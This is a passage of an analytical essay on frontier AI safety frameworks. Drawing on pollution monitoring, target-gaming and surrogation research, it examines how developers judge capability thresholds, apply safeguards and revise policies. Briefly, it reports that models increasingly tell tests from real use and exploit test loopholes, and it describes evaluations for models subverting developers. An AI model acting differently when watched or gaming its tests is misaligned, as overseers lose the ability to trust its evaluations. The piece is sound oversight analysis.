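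The third choice is to limit deterioration. For example, a rule could require the successor to OpenAI's Astra to match Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on the same cyberattack tests. This doesn't depend on any estimate of catastrophic risk, and it would catch a gradual weakening of safeguards that never crosses a threshold. However, it lets later models keep the first model's weaknesses, and it gives a developer a reason not to exceed the requirement, since a better score becomes the next minimum. Some declines are also worthwhile, for instance if a model has been refusing ordinary security work. The rule could handle these as the water rule does, by allowing a decline only after someone has justified it in public.

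Baseline safeguards and an early-warning level are the easiest requirements to start with, because several developers have already used them and neither requires a numerical estimate of catastrophic risk. If a developer drops its baseline safeguards or lengthens the time between tests, it should recalculate the threshold, because the threshold may have been low enough only with those protections in place.

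## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

The people who decide whether a model has reached a threshold usually work for the company that would face the consequences. If they find that it has, the company may have to add expensive safeguards, delay a release or halt training. The company can avoid these consequences by making the model less dangerous, but also by testing less thoroughly or interpreting unclear results in its own favor. Its effort then shifts from reducing the danger to staying under the threshold on paper. Economists have measured this shift in pollution control, where officials face a similar temptation and researchers can check their figures.

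### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

In the 2000s, the Chinese government graded cities partly on their number of "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index stayed below 100. From 2006 to 2010, a city got no points for air quality if fewer than 30% of its days qualified and the full 20 points if more than 85% did, with a sliding scale in between. The grades affected officials' careers, and the central government relied on readings that the cities reported themselves.

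In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) looked for signs of tampering in daily air pollution readings from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. Nobody fully controls how polluted a given day is, so days slightly under the cut-off should be about as common as days slightly over it. If officials lower the readings that are slightly over, there will be a surplus of days just under the cut-off and a sudden drop just above it. About half of the cities showed this pattern for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across), the pollutant that usually decided whether a day qualified. Ghanem and Zhang did not find it for sulfur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely affected the number of qualifying days. Suspicious readings were also more common on clear days with little wind, when a falsely low figure would look plausible.

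The two researchers call their evidence suggestive because they had no independent measurements for most cities. A temporary driving ban can also bring a day under the cut-off, but it does so by reducing pollution, and it shouldn't produce a sharp break. In *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*, Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020) later estimated that officials had manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year, or 10 to 42 days in a year with 250 of them.

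### American air on monitoring days

The US EPA lets many sites sample particles only every sixth day, because daily sampling costs about twice as much, and it publishes the sampling calendar in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used a NASA satellite to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. The air was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days, which is about the same as the gap between weekdays and weekends.

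Weather and business don't follow a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain except as a response to the monitoring schedule. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day. Where agencies had closed sites that sampled every sixth day, a gap of about 2% disappeared because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days.

The gap also varied with recent air quality, exceeding 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual standard and disappearing when the air was well within that standard. On monitored days, local governments were 10% more likely to issue pollution advisories, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. That increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 advisories Zou examined, so it probably explains little of the gap. The readings could be accurate and still come from unusually clean days.

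Local agencies may also switch off air-quality monitors when they expect bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 American monitors in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that seemed to skip sampling at those times. One monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on days when the local government expected bad air.

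### Factories above and below a water monitor

A water monitor can detect only pollution from upstream. China built its national monitoring network in the 1990s, mostly for scientific purposes, and in 2003 the government began linking officials' promotions to the readings. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compared factories just upstream of the monitors with factories just downstream.

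Near 161 monitoring stations, polluting factories upstream released at least 57% less organic pollution than those downstream. They also got at least 24% less output from the same labor and equipment, because officials had made them invest in cleaner processes. A study by He and colleagues found no such productivity gap before 2003 and none in industries that don't pollute. The gap was concentrated within about five kilometers of a monitor and in cities whose leaders still had a chance of promotion.

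The policy did more than move pollution around, since China's total industrial discharges of organic pollution began to fall after 2003. But officials focused their efforts where they would improve the monitors' readings, and people living just downstream of a monitor got much less protection than people just upstream.

### What automatic monitoring changed

Until 2012, Chinese cities could leave their most polluted hours out of the air quality record or report a lower number. The government then connected the monitors to a system that sends readings to the central authorities in real time and flags stations whose readings differ from those nearby. The instruments and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities.

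Reported PM10 immediately rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35% of the average after the switch, and stayed higher. Satellite data showed no change in the air itself. Greenstone and colleagues had enough data to examine 74 cities separately and found significant underreporting in 33 of them. Poorer and more polluted cities underreported more. After the switch, readings no longer bunched just under the official cut-offs.

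The size of the jump suggests that officials did much more than adjust readings that narrowly missed the cut-off. If a city lowered every reading by the same proportion, there would be no break at the blue-sky cut-off, and the test would not detect the manipulation.

But automation did not solve the other problem. He et al. found that the gap between upstream and downstream factories was larger at automated water stations. Officials who could no longer alter the readings apparently put more pressure on the few factories that affected them. A regulator therefore needs measurements that officials can't change, taken at times and places they can't predict.

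### Pressure on assessments at Anthropic

No statistical test like these exists for AI. The pollution researchers had thousands of daily readings, a numerical cut-off or a known monitoring point, and often satellite data that the officials didn't control. AI developers have published only a small number of findings, mostly about thresholds described in words, and they choose which tests to run and report. Nobody can show whether their results bunch just under a threshold. The evidence comes from insiders, company documents and a few outside reviews.

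Karnofsky felt pressure to find Anthropic's models below their thresholds because, under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, for novel weapons or dramatically faster AI research, would have forced the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. Staff knew this could be extremely damaging to the company, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in it. He says these "distortive pressures" also affected judgments about whether the safeguards were on track to be strong enough, though he doesn't think any of the company's calls were unreasonable.

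That reassurance is hard to verify, because people under pressure to reach a conclusion have trouble noticing how the pressure affects them. His claim that the pressure exists is more credible. He used it to argue for loosening the policy, but it also meant admitting a weakness in his own company's process. In Zou's data, the distortion was greatest near the standard. If AI is similar, the pressure will be strongest for models close to a threshold, where the evidence is also least clear.

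The table lists five determinations about recent models.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Finding | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic could not rule out a crossing | ASL-3 protections |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Automating entry-level AI research | Not crossed, but harder to rule out | A promise to report on sabotage risk for more capable models |
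| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automating entry-level AI research | Not crossed, with growing difficulty in ruling it out | A published report on sabotage risk |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Help with known weapons | Anthropic found it hard to be confident | Release with ASL-3 protections |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Critical cybersecurity capability | Possible crossing, later confirmed | A pause in some training, then added safeguards |

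The Astra case shows that a developer can announce that it has crossed a threshold even when doing so is to its disadvantage, though the evidence was unusually hard to dispute. Anthropic's cases show more about what happens when the evidence is ambiguous.

### Safeguards without a finding

TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It could rule this out for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, which it released under the baseline standard. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company calling the Opus 4 decision a "precautionary and provisional action". Other developers made similar decisions that year. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies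 added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-resourced randomized trial. Anthropic was right to apply the extra protections while it was still unsure. If its policy had required proof that the threshold had been crossed, Opus 4 and its successors might have gone without them for that whole period.

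Acting early was also relatively easy, because Anthropic had spent months building the filters and could add them without delaying the model's release. The decision therefore doesn't show what the company would do with the same degree of doubt if the required response were a long pause.

### The AI research threshold

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic later redefined its AI research threshold in terms of the overall rate of progress.

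Anthropic at first relied heavily on automated tests. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report published with the model, lists tasks such as training a language model and writing a compiler. Anthropic also surveyed staff who used the model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the automated tests for the results to help show that it had not crossed the threshold. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes the system card as saying that the model had "saturated" them. In one test, the model made a program run 427 times faster. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical analysis on the forum LessWrong.

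Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic still determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had likewise applied the weapons filters without finding that a threshold had been crossed.

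The finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines how Anthropic conducted it. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven employees chose the lowest answer, and five chose something else. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

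The lowest option on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, all of them would have chosen it, and the survey would have looked unanimous even though a 45% chance is far from ruling something out. METR recommends adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

METR also criticized the survey's framing. Anthropic told staff in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed the next level of protections. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Even if staff were equally likely to misread the question in either direction, these follow-ups would correct only the mistakes that made the model look more capable. METR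 saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though METR read only summaries of these conversations.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't yet have the evidence from use when it had to decide whether to release the model. METR's conclusion also doesn't cover Claude Mythos Preview or any other more capable model.

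A more basic objection is that staff could have answered correctly and still missed the danger. METR points out that AI could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyze the results while people only chose the direction of research. This would not fully automate the work, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously. If Anthropic treats "not fully automated" as "low risk", it has substituted the threshold for the concern behind it.

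Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 two months later under the same ASL-3 standard. Mowshowitz, the blogger who criticized the company's new policy, thought releasing Opus 4.6 with those protections was correct, but argued in the post *Claude Opus 4.6* that the process was breaking down and not on track to give reliable answers about the next generation of models.

### Anthropic's 2024 list of lapses

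Biased judgment is only one way to get a reassuring result, because weak tests produce one too. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic published four instances in which it had fallen short of the full letter of its requirements. The best known is the round of tests it finished three days late. The others concern the quality of the tests:

- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best attempt.
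- In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for, so staff relied on past observations and rough predictions.
- Staff replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones they considered better, without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The missing techniques are the most worrying, because leaving them out can only make a model look weaker. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. It will probably fail if testers let it try once, but if they let it try ten times and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). An attacker can try as often as they like. A margin is supposed to cover errors in the tests, but Anthropic didn't know how large its margin was.

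Few companies would have published such a list. But Anthropic also drew from it the convenient lesson that its policies needed more flexibility as well as better tracking of compliance. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That may well have improved the tests, but it also gave a model more time to improve before anyone checked it.

Better testing technique may not be enough in future. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in the tests. Even if the testers are honest, a model that behaves differently during a test creates the same problem as a city that cleans its air only every sixth day, when the air is measured.

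### Ways to make an honest finding easier

A developer can commit to applying safeguards unless its tests rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. It then has a reason to run better tests, because vague results would oblige it to apply the safeguards. But with very capable models some doubt nearly always remains, so the rule could come to require safeguards for models that don't need them. It therefore works best for safeguards a company can tolerate applying unnecessarily, such as filters on a few topics. Few companies would accept a pause of a year or more on the same basis, and if one had promised such a pause, its staff would face strong pressure to find that the doubt had gone away.

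Outside testers have less to lose from an unwelcome answer, but they often lack time. The first part of *Claude Opus 4.6* says they get only days before a release. METR's review took about seven weeks and began after the model was public. Testers may also depend on the company they are testing. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. A discussant's slides on a study of Chinese pollution control, *Strategic Capture Of Monitors* (2026), describe collusive ties that formed through procurement and were followed by underreporting.

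Karnofsky raises a different objection, that a reviewer who has seen confidential material can criticize the company unfairly and the company can't answer without revealing secrets. Qualified reviewers without social or financial ties to the company's staff are also hard to find. These are good reasons to choose reviewers carefully, but they don't justify relying on 16 employees instead.

In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic instead weakened the automatic consequences of a finding. Its risk reports now describe the level of risk, and no particular conclusion forces the company to pause. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier. The pollution research offers some indirect support. Zou found no gap around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants with no legal standard. He and colleagues also used an emissions database that Chinese law bars officials from using to punish factories, and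 argue that the factories therefore had little reason to lie.

But a finding with no consequences may not protect anyone. Chinese officials began to clean up the rivers when their promotions depended on the readings, and this reduced pollution despite the distortion. A developer that can report a high risk and still release the model has become more candid, but not necessarily safer. Anthropic would have to explain such a decision in its risk report, and the embarrassment might deter it, but this is a much weaker constraint than the old promise.

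A framework could instead increase the consequences in steps as the evidence of danger gets stronger. An inconclusive result might trigger affordable safeguards and a deadline for better tests, a probable crossing might limit the release to vetted customers, and only strong evidence of extreme danger would stop development. Less would then depend on each judgment, so staff would have less reason to avoid making it. However, each step would create another threshold to stay under, and a company could remain on the lower steps indefinitely by never resolving the doubt. To prevent that, the framework could automatically move the model up a step if the company misses the deadline.

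Some improvements to the tests would be easy to make. A developer could fix the wording and the passing score before it sees any results, and publish staff's original survey answers alongside any revisions. If it follows up on alarming answers, it should follow up on an equal number of reassuring ones. It could also let outsiders retest a released model on dates and tasks the company doesn't know in advance, which would come closest to showing what scheduled tests miss.

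## Meeting the required safeguards without losing sight of the risk

Once a developer accepts that a model has crossed a threshold, its staff stop asking what the model can do and start asking whether the required safeguards are in place. That question is much easier to answer than how much risk remains. A completed list of safeguards is a proxy for low risk, but people who spend months completing one can come to see it as the purpose of the work. Accounting researchers have produced this effect in laboratory experiments and tested what prevents it.

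### Surrogation in the laboratory

Companies often translate a strategy such as better service into a number, such as a customer survey score. Managers may then act as though the score were the service, which *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) named surrogation. The paper attributes this to people's tendency, documented in psychology, to answer an easier question when they face a hard one. In its two experiments, surrogation was more common when pay depended on one measure of a strategy than when it depended on several, probably because several measures sometimes disagree, which reminds people that none of them is the strategy.

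A year later, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) tested whether people surrogate less if they help to set the strategy. Choosing the strategy reduced surrogation, but the researchers were surprised to find no such benefit from deliberating about it. If the same holds for AI developers, asking engineers for their views on a safeguard standard may do little good unless they also help to decide what it should be.

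Bentley (2019), in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, tested a different remedy, letting people explain themselves. Experienced chess players acted as either employees or bosses. The employees studied games in progress and bet on whether white or black would win. For each game they saw the material count, which compares the pieces each side has left but ignores where they stand. A chess program's score, which includes position, is a better guide to who is winning.

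SF Magazine's *Let Me Explain!* gives two of the games as an example. The program rated the leading side's advantage almost identically, at 4.34 and 4.36, so a good player should bet about the same on both. But the material count was 4 in the first game and 0 in the second, where the whole advantage came from position. Bentley therefore measured bias as a player's average bet on games like the first minus their average bet on games like the second.

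Employees bet on ten games for themselves, ten on behalf of a boss, and then ten more for themselves. The boss divided a bonus among four employees after seeing their bets and the material counts, but never saw the boards or who won. All the employees wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but the boss saw these explanations in only one of the two groups.

Employees whose boss saw only the numbers began to favor games with a material advantage. They kept doing so after the boss was gone, when it could only cost them money, which suggests they had come to believe in the measure. Employees whose boss read their explanations bet much as they had before. Both groups wrote explanations, so writing alone can't account for the difference. It mattered that the person awarding the bonus would read the explanations, even without being able to check them.

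These experiments show that surrogation happens and what can reduce it, but they provide little evidence of how large the effect would be in a company. The participants made small decisions in short sessions, while a developer's staff work together for years and can correct each other. Bentley could also use the chess program as an independent check on whether a bet was good or distorted, and nobody has an equivalent for catastrophic AI risk. The bosses had no reason to prefer one explanation over another, whereas an executive reading a report on safeguards may want the model released.

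### Schools and hospitals

Studies of real targets have found more mixed results. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, American schools faced sanctions if too few of their students passed state tests. The economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach reported in 2010 that reading and math scores in Chicago rose noticeably for students in the middle of the range, but not for the weakest. They found a similar pattern after the city introduced its own program in 1996.

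A pass mark gives schools a reason to do this. If the mark is 50, raising one student from 47 to 51 improves the school's result, but raising another from 15 to 35 does not, even though the second student has learned far more. The law's stated purpose was to leave no child behind, but progress by the students furthest behind counted least.

The same kind of pressure can also do lasting good. A 2016 study by David Deming and colleagues followed Texas students from the 1990s into their mid-twenties. In schools at risk of the lowest rating, low-scoring students did better on the tests and later earned more. But some schools with a chance of a higher rating moved low-scoring students into special education, which exempted them from the tests, and those students later earned less. The schools faced the same tests, but the results depended on whether it was easier to teach struggling students or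 to exempt them.

English hospitals had similar choices. In the early 2000s the government gave them star ratings based largely on waiting times, and managers of failing hospitals could lose their jobs. One rule required emergency departments to treat and then admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. In 2006 Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood collected evidence of gaming. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the clock started only when they came in, and some brought in extra staff for the week when performance was measured. Official figures for 2004–05 put 96% of patients within the limit, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said their visit had taken four hours or less.

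The worst case they described involved a different target, for new patients' waiting times. Bristol Eye Hospital met it by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital itself estimated that at least 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result over two years.

Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye later studied how the four-hour rule affected patients' health. They used the cluster of departures just before the four-hour mark to estimate how long patients would have waited without the rule. The rule cut affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people, sometimes apparently just to meet the four-hour limit. Yet deaths among affected patients within 30 days fell by about 14%, and the evidence suggested that this was due to the shorter waits rather than the extra admissions.

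Both findings about the four-hour rule can be true, because a target can distort decisions and still save lives. Gruber and colleagues provide stronger evidence on whether the rule served its purpose, since a hospital can't lower its death rate by keeping patients in an ambulance. But their evidence covers only emergency patients, so it would not have shown harm like that in Bristol.

The four-hour rule worked better than the pass mark partly because every patient's wait eventually approaches four hours, so staff had a reason to hurry for nearly everyone. Shorter waits also benefited patients directly. In Texas and Bristol, the serious harm fell on people who weren't counted. A drafter can look for the same danger in a safeguard standard by asking who or what the required work leaves out, and whether meeting the standard takes effort away from them. The drafter also needs a measure of the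 outcome, separate from the standard, to learn whether the effort helped.

### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed the standard. ASL-3 protects against misuse of the model by its users and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters.

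In October 2024, Anthropic planned to back up its filters and access controls with slower monitoring of finished conversations and a procedure for finding and fixing jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). It also had to keep the filters cheap to run and get the companies that offer its models on other platforms to use the same protections.

This was Karnofsky's main example of work that Anthropic would not have done as well without a published goal, and it looks like the four-hour rule at its best. But he is uncertain whether the protection was worth all the effort. Anthropic made its models very hard to jailbreak on a few subjects, and it might have reduced risk more by making them moderately hard to jailbreak on many. The models' resistance to jailbreaks is well documented, but the benefit to the public is only inferred from it. There is no equivalent of the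 death rate, because nobody knows how many attacks the filters have prevented.

The security half went less well. Anthropic's 2024 plan listed 17 kinds of measure, from updating employees' laptops to planting fake model weights as bait for intruders, but Karnofsky says the company concentrated on a few, above all limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These limits work because the weights are so large. A thief would need about 13 minutes to copy a one-terabyte model at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the security team time to notice.

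Karnofsky considers the limits a reasonable bet, and says the standard also led Anthropic to expand its security staff. But he worries that the push to prevent weight theft came at the expense of ordinary security. If he is right, this repeated the problem in Bristol, where seeing new patients came at the expense of follow-up appointments. This is one insider's judgment, and Anthropic has not published anything that would let an outsider compare its security with and without the standard.

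Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant that even a technically skilled employee with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, a requirement Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not require protection against such employees, in which case, he says, Anthropic would probably have met it without the limits on outgoing data. A company can hardly judge whether its security is sufficient if its staff disagree about whom it should stop.

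On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy, which settled the question in favor of the reading that was easier to meet. The policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard, but the amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

The change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. The danger behind the threshold for chemical and biological weapons was that many people would get an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and judged that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. For the threshold on automating AI research, the main concern was sabotage by the model, which doesn't depend on theft.

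This is the right kind of reasoning, because it focuses on the harm the standard was meant to prevent. But the small number of employees who could steal the weights doesn't limit the number of eventual users, because one of them could post the weights online and give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic could reply that such a theft is very unlikely, but the change log contains no estimate of its probability. The amendment was also harder to trust because it let the company meet the standard just as the standard was about to apply.

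### Arguing about the risk that remains

In its first policy, Anthropic defined each safety level by a list of required controls. It made the ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive in October 2024, and in 2026 it stopped specifying controls for future levels, calling such lists "overly rigid". For more capable models, it instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that certain people, or the models themselves, will not cause a catastrophe. It still uses the ASL label for protections already in place.

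In the table of recommendations, Anthropic's own plan for models that can help people with basic training make known weapons is to keep filters "at least as robust" as its first ones. A developer could do that for years while attackers improved and the risk rose. The industry-wide recommendation is that developers argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That argument fails if attackers get better, whether or not the filters have changed. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommendation at this capability level but doesn't guarantee it.

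An argument of this kind also has to cover how the safeguards work together. The made-up model from earlier triples attackers' chances and so adds a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year. Suppose a filter stops 90% of dangerous requests, and monitoring catches 90% of those that get through. If the two fail independently, 1% of dangerous requests succeed and the remaining risk is 0.02 in 10,000 a year. If every trick that gets past the filter also gets past the monitoring, 10% succeed and the remaining risk is ten times higher, though a checklist would show two working safeguards in both cases.

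Anthropic now makes its own arguments in Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. For each way a model could cause a catastrophe, a report must describe the evidence about the model's abilities, the safeguards and how well they work, and the absolute risk that remains. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The reports cover public models and some that only Anthropic's staff can use. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier developer provides a structured explanation of why it decided to proceed.

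Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If the company relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision.

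The reports may also discourage later backsliding. If Anthropic describes a safeguard in one, it must maintain the safeguard or disclose the change, usually in the next report. The report Anthropic wrote when it activated ASL-3, explaining why its protections met the standard, had a similar effect. Karnofsky says that gathering the material for it showed staff where the protections were weakest. Since then, when someone has proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. As with Bentley's chess players, people seem to decide differently when they expect to explain their decisions to a reader who matters.

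OpenAI has adopted safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power have long relied on similar documents. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in older industries, because each new level of capability brings behavior nobody predicted.

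OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, explains where the cases fit. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, so it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring it. As the model gets more access, its own tendencies and the controls around it matter more. Reviewers therefore have to decide whether the protections as a whole are sufficient for that model at that level of access, and protections that were sufficient at one stage could be inadequate at the next.

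The parts of such an argument depend on each other, as in a set of claims that the evaluation group Apollo Research is testing at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the claims are that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The third claim is weak evidence without the fourth, because a company that can't detect attempts would also record none. If the four claims were separate items on a checklist, meeting three of them would look like a good result.

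### The discretion that arguments allow

The main objection to this approach is that it gives the developer more room to decide in its own favor. An auditor can check whether two people must approve access to model weights, but readers can disagree about whether an argument is "strong", and the company chooses the evidence and knows much more about the model than anyone outside. Williams and Freund note that independent review of the Risk Reports is required only under narrow conditions, so until those are met Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy forces a Risk Report to be good. He expects pressure to come from people comparing different companies' reports, which only works if other companies publish them.

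Karnofsky compares the recommended system to drug approval, in which the company chooses how to make its case. But a drug company has to convince a regulator that can reject the drug. Anthropic agrees that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' arguments are adequate. Until they do, the people who approve Anthropic's reports are also responsible for the company's success.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who worked on it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. They missed serious fire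 hazards that a careful study should have found. A developer whose models have not yet caused a catastrophe could easily make the same assumption.

Checklists don't remove discretion either. Under ASL-3, Anthropic used much of its discretion to decide who counted as an attacker, which it did in a footnote. Critics can at least challenge a weak argument, but a long checklist can hide the fact that nobody has estimated the remaining risk.

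A framework could combine a short list of controls that no one may waive, whatever their argument, such as filters on weapons requests and joint approval for access to the weights, with a required written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The people who run the safeguards should help choose them, given what Choi and colleagues found. The argument should include the best evidence against its conclusion and a statement of what result would overturn it, such as one jailbreak that gets past both the filter and the monitoring. In Bentley's experiment, employees began to favor the measure unless the person awarding the bonus read their explanations, so the argument should go to someone who can stop the release and whose pay doesn't depend on it.

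## Changing a threshold: telling learning from retreat

Developers have to revise thresholds as they learn more about models and the harm those models could do. But any revision can also drop part of the commitment, and whoever proposes it will almost always call it an improvement. American officials revised their export limits on supercomputers for a decade, with a good reason each time, and ended up with controls that protected very little.

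### A limit that followed the market

In 1991 the United States restricted the export of supercomputers, which it defined as computers that could perform 195 million theoretical operations per second. It wanted to stop foreign governments from using them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, so officials kept raising the limit. When President Clinton left office in January 2001, the limit for sales to China and Russia was 85 billion operations per second, more than 430 times the original figure.

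The increases made sense because requiring a license for a machine that anyone can buy achieves little. But officials based the new figures mainly on what manufacturers were about to sell in large numbers, and did little to find out what a weapons program could do with that much computing power. Engineers had also learned to link many cheap, unrestricted computers into clusters that could match a supercomputer. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, called the controls ineffective because of these clusters. President Bush still raised the limit again in 2002, to 190,000 million, and the government kept the same measure until 2006.

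Raising a limit can fix it if it has become too strict, but not if it measures the wrong thing. Once clusters of computers were common, no limit on the speed of a single machine could keep computing power from a determined government. Officials kept debating how high to set the limit when they needed to ask whether it still served its purpose.

### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the best-documented history of any AI framework, because the company keeps the old versions online and gives a reason for each change. The table is based on Anthropic's change log.

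| Version | Thresholds | What crossing one triggers | Overall promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, September 2023 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomy | A fixed list of controls, and a pause if they aren't ready | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophe unless safeguards keep risk acceptable |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Help with weapons; speeding up AI research; autonomy becomes a "checkpoint" | Safeguards defined by results instead of a list; at the checkpoint, more testing | Same |
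| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds help for state weapons programs; splits AI research into two levels | Same approach | Same |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Unchanged | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Same |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Known weapons; novel weapons; sabotage by AI; a single level for AI research | The company's own plans; stronger measures become recommendations to the industry | The benefits of its models should exceed their costs |
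| 3.1, April 2026 | AI research reworded | Unchanged; Anthropic notes that it may still choose to pause | Same |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged; the Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews | Same |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel weapons reworded | Unchanged | Same |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research reworded again | Unchanged | Same |

Anthropic changed its overall promise only once, in February 2026, but it had already loosened some of the rules for carrying out that promise. In October 2024, it stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. That explanation is reasonable, but the change also made it harder for outsiders to check whether Anthropic had run the tests it promised.

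In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that thresholds don't fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later it released its first model under ASL-3, about when it would have had to publish its tests for ASL-4. The argument about levels may be correct, but Anthropic had known how its levels worked since 2023 and dropped the promise just before it fell due.

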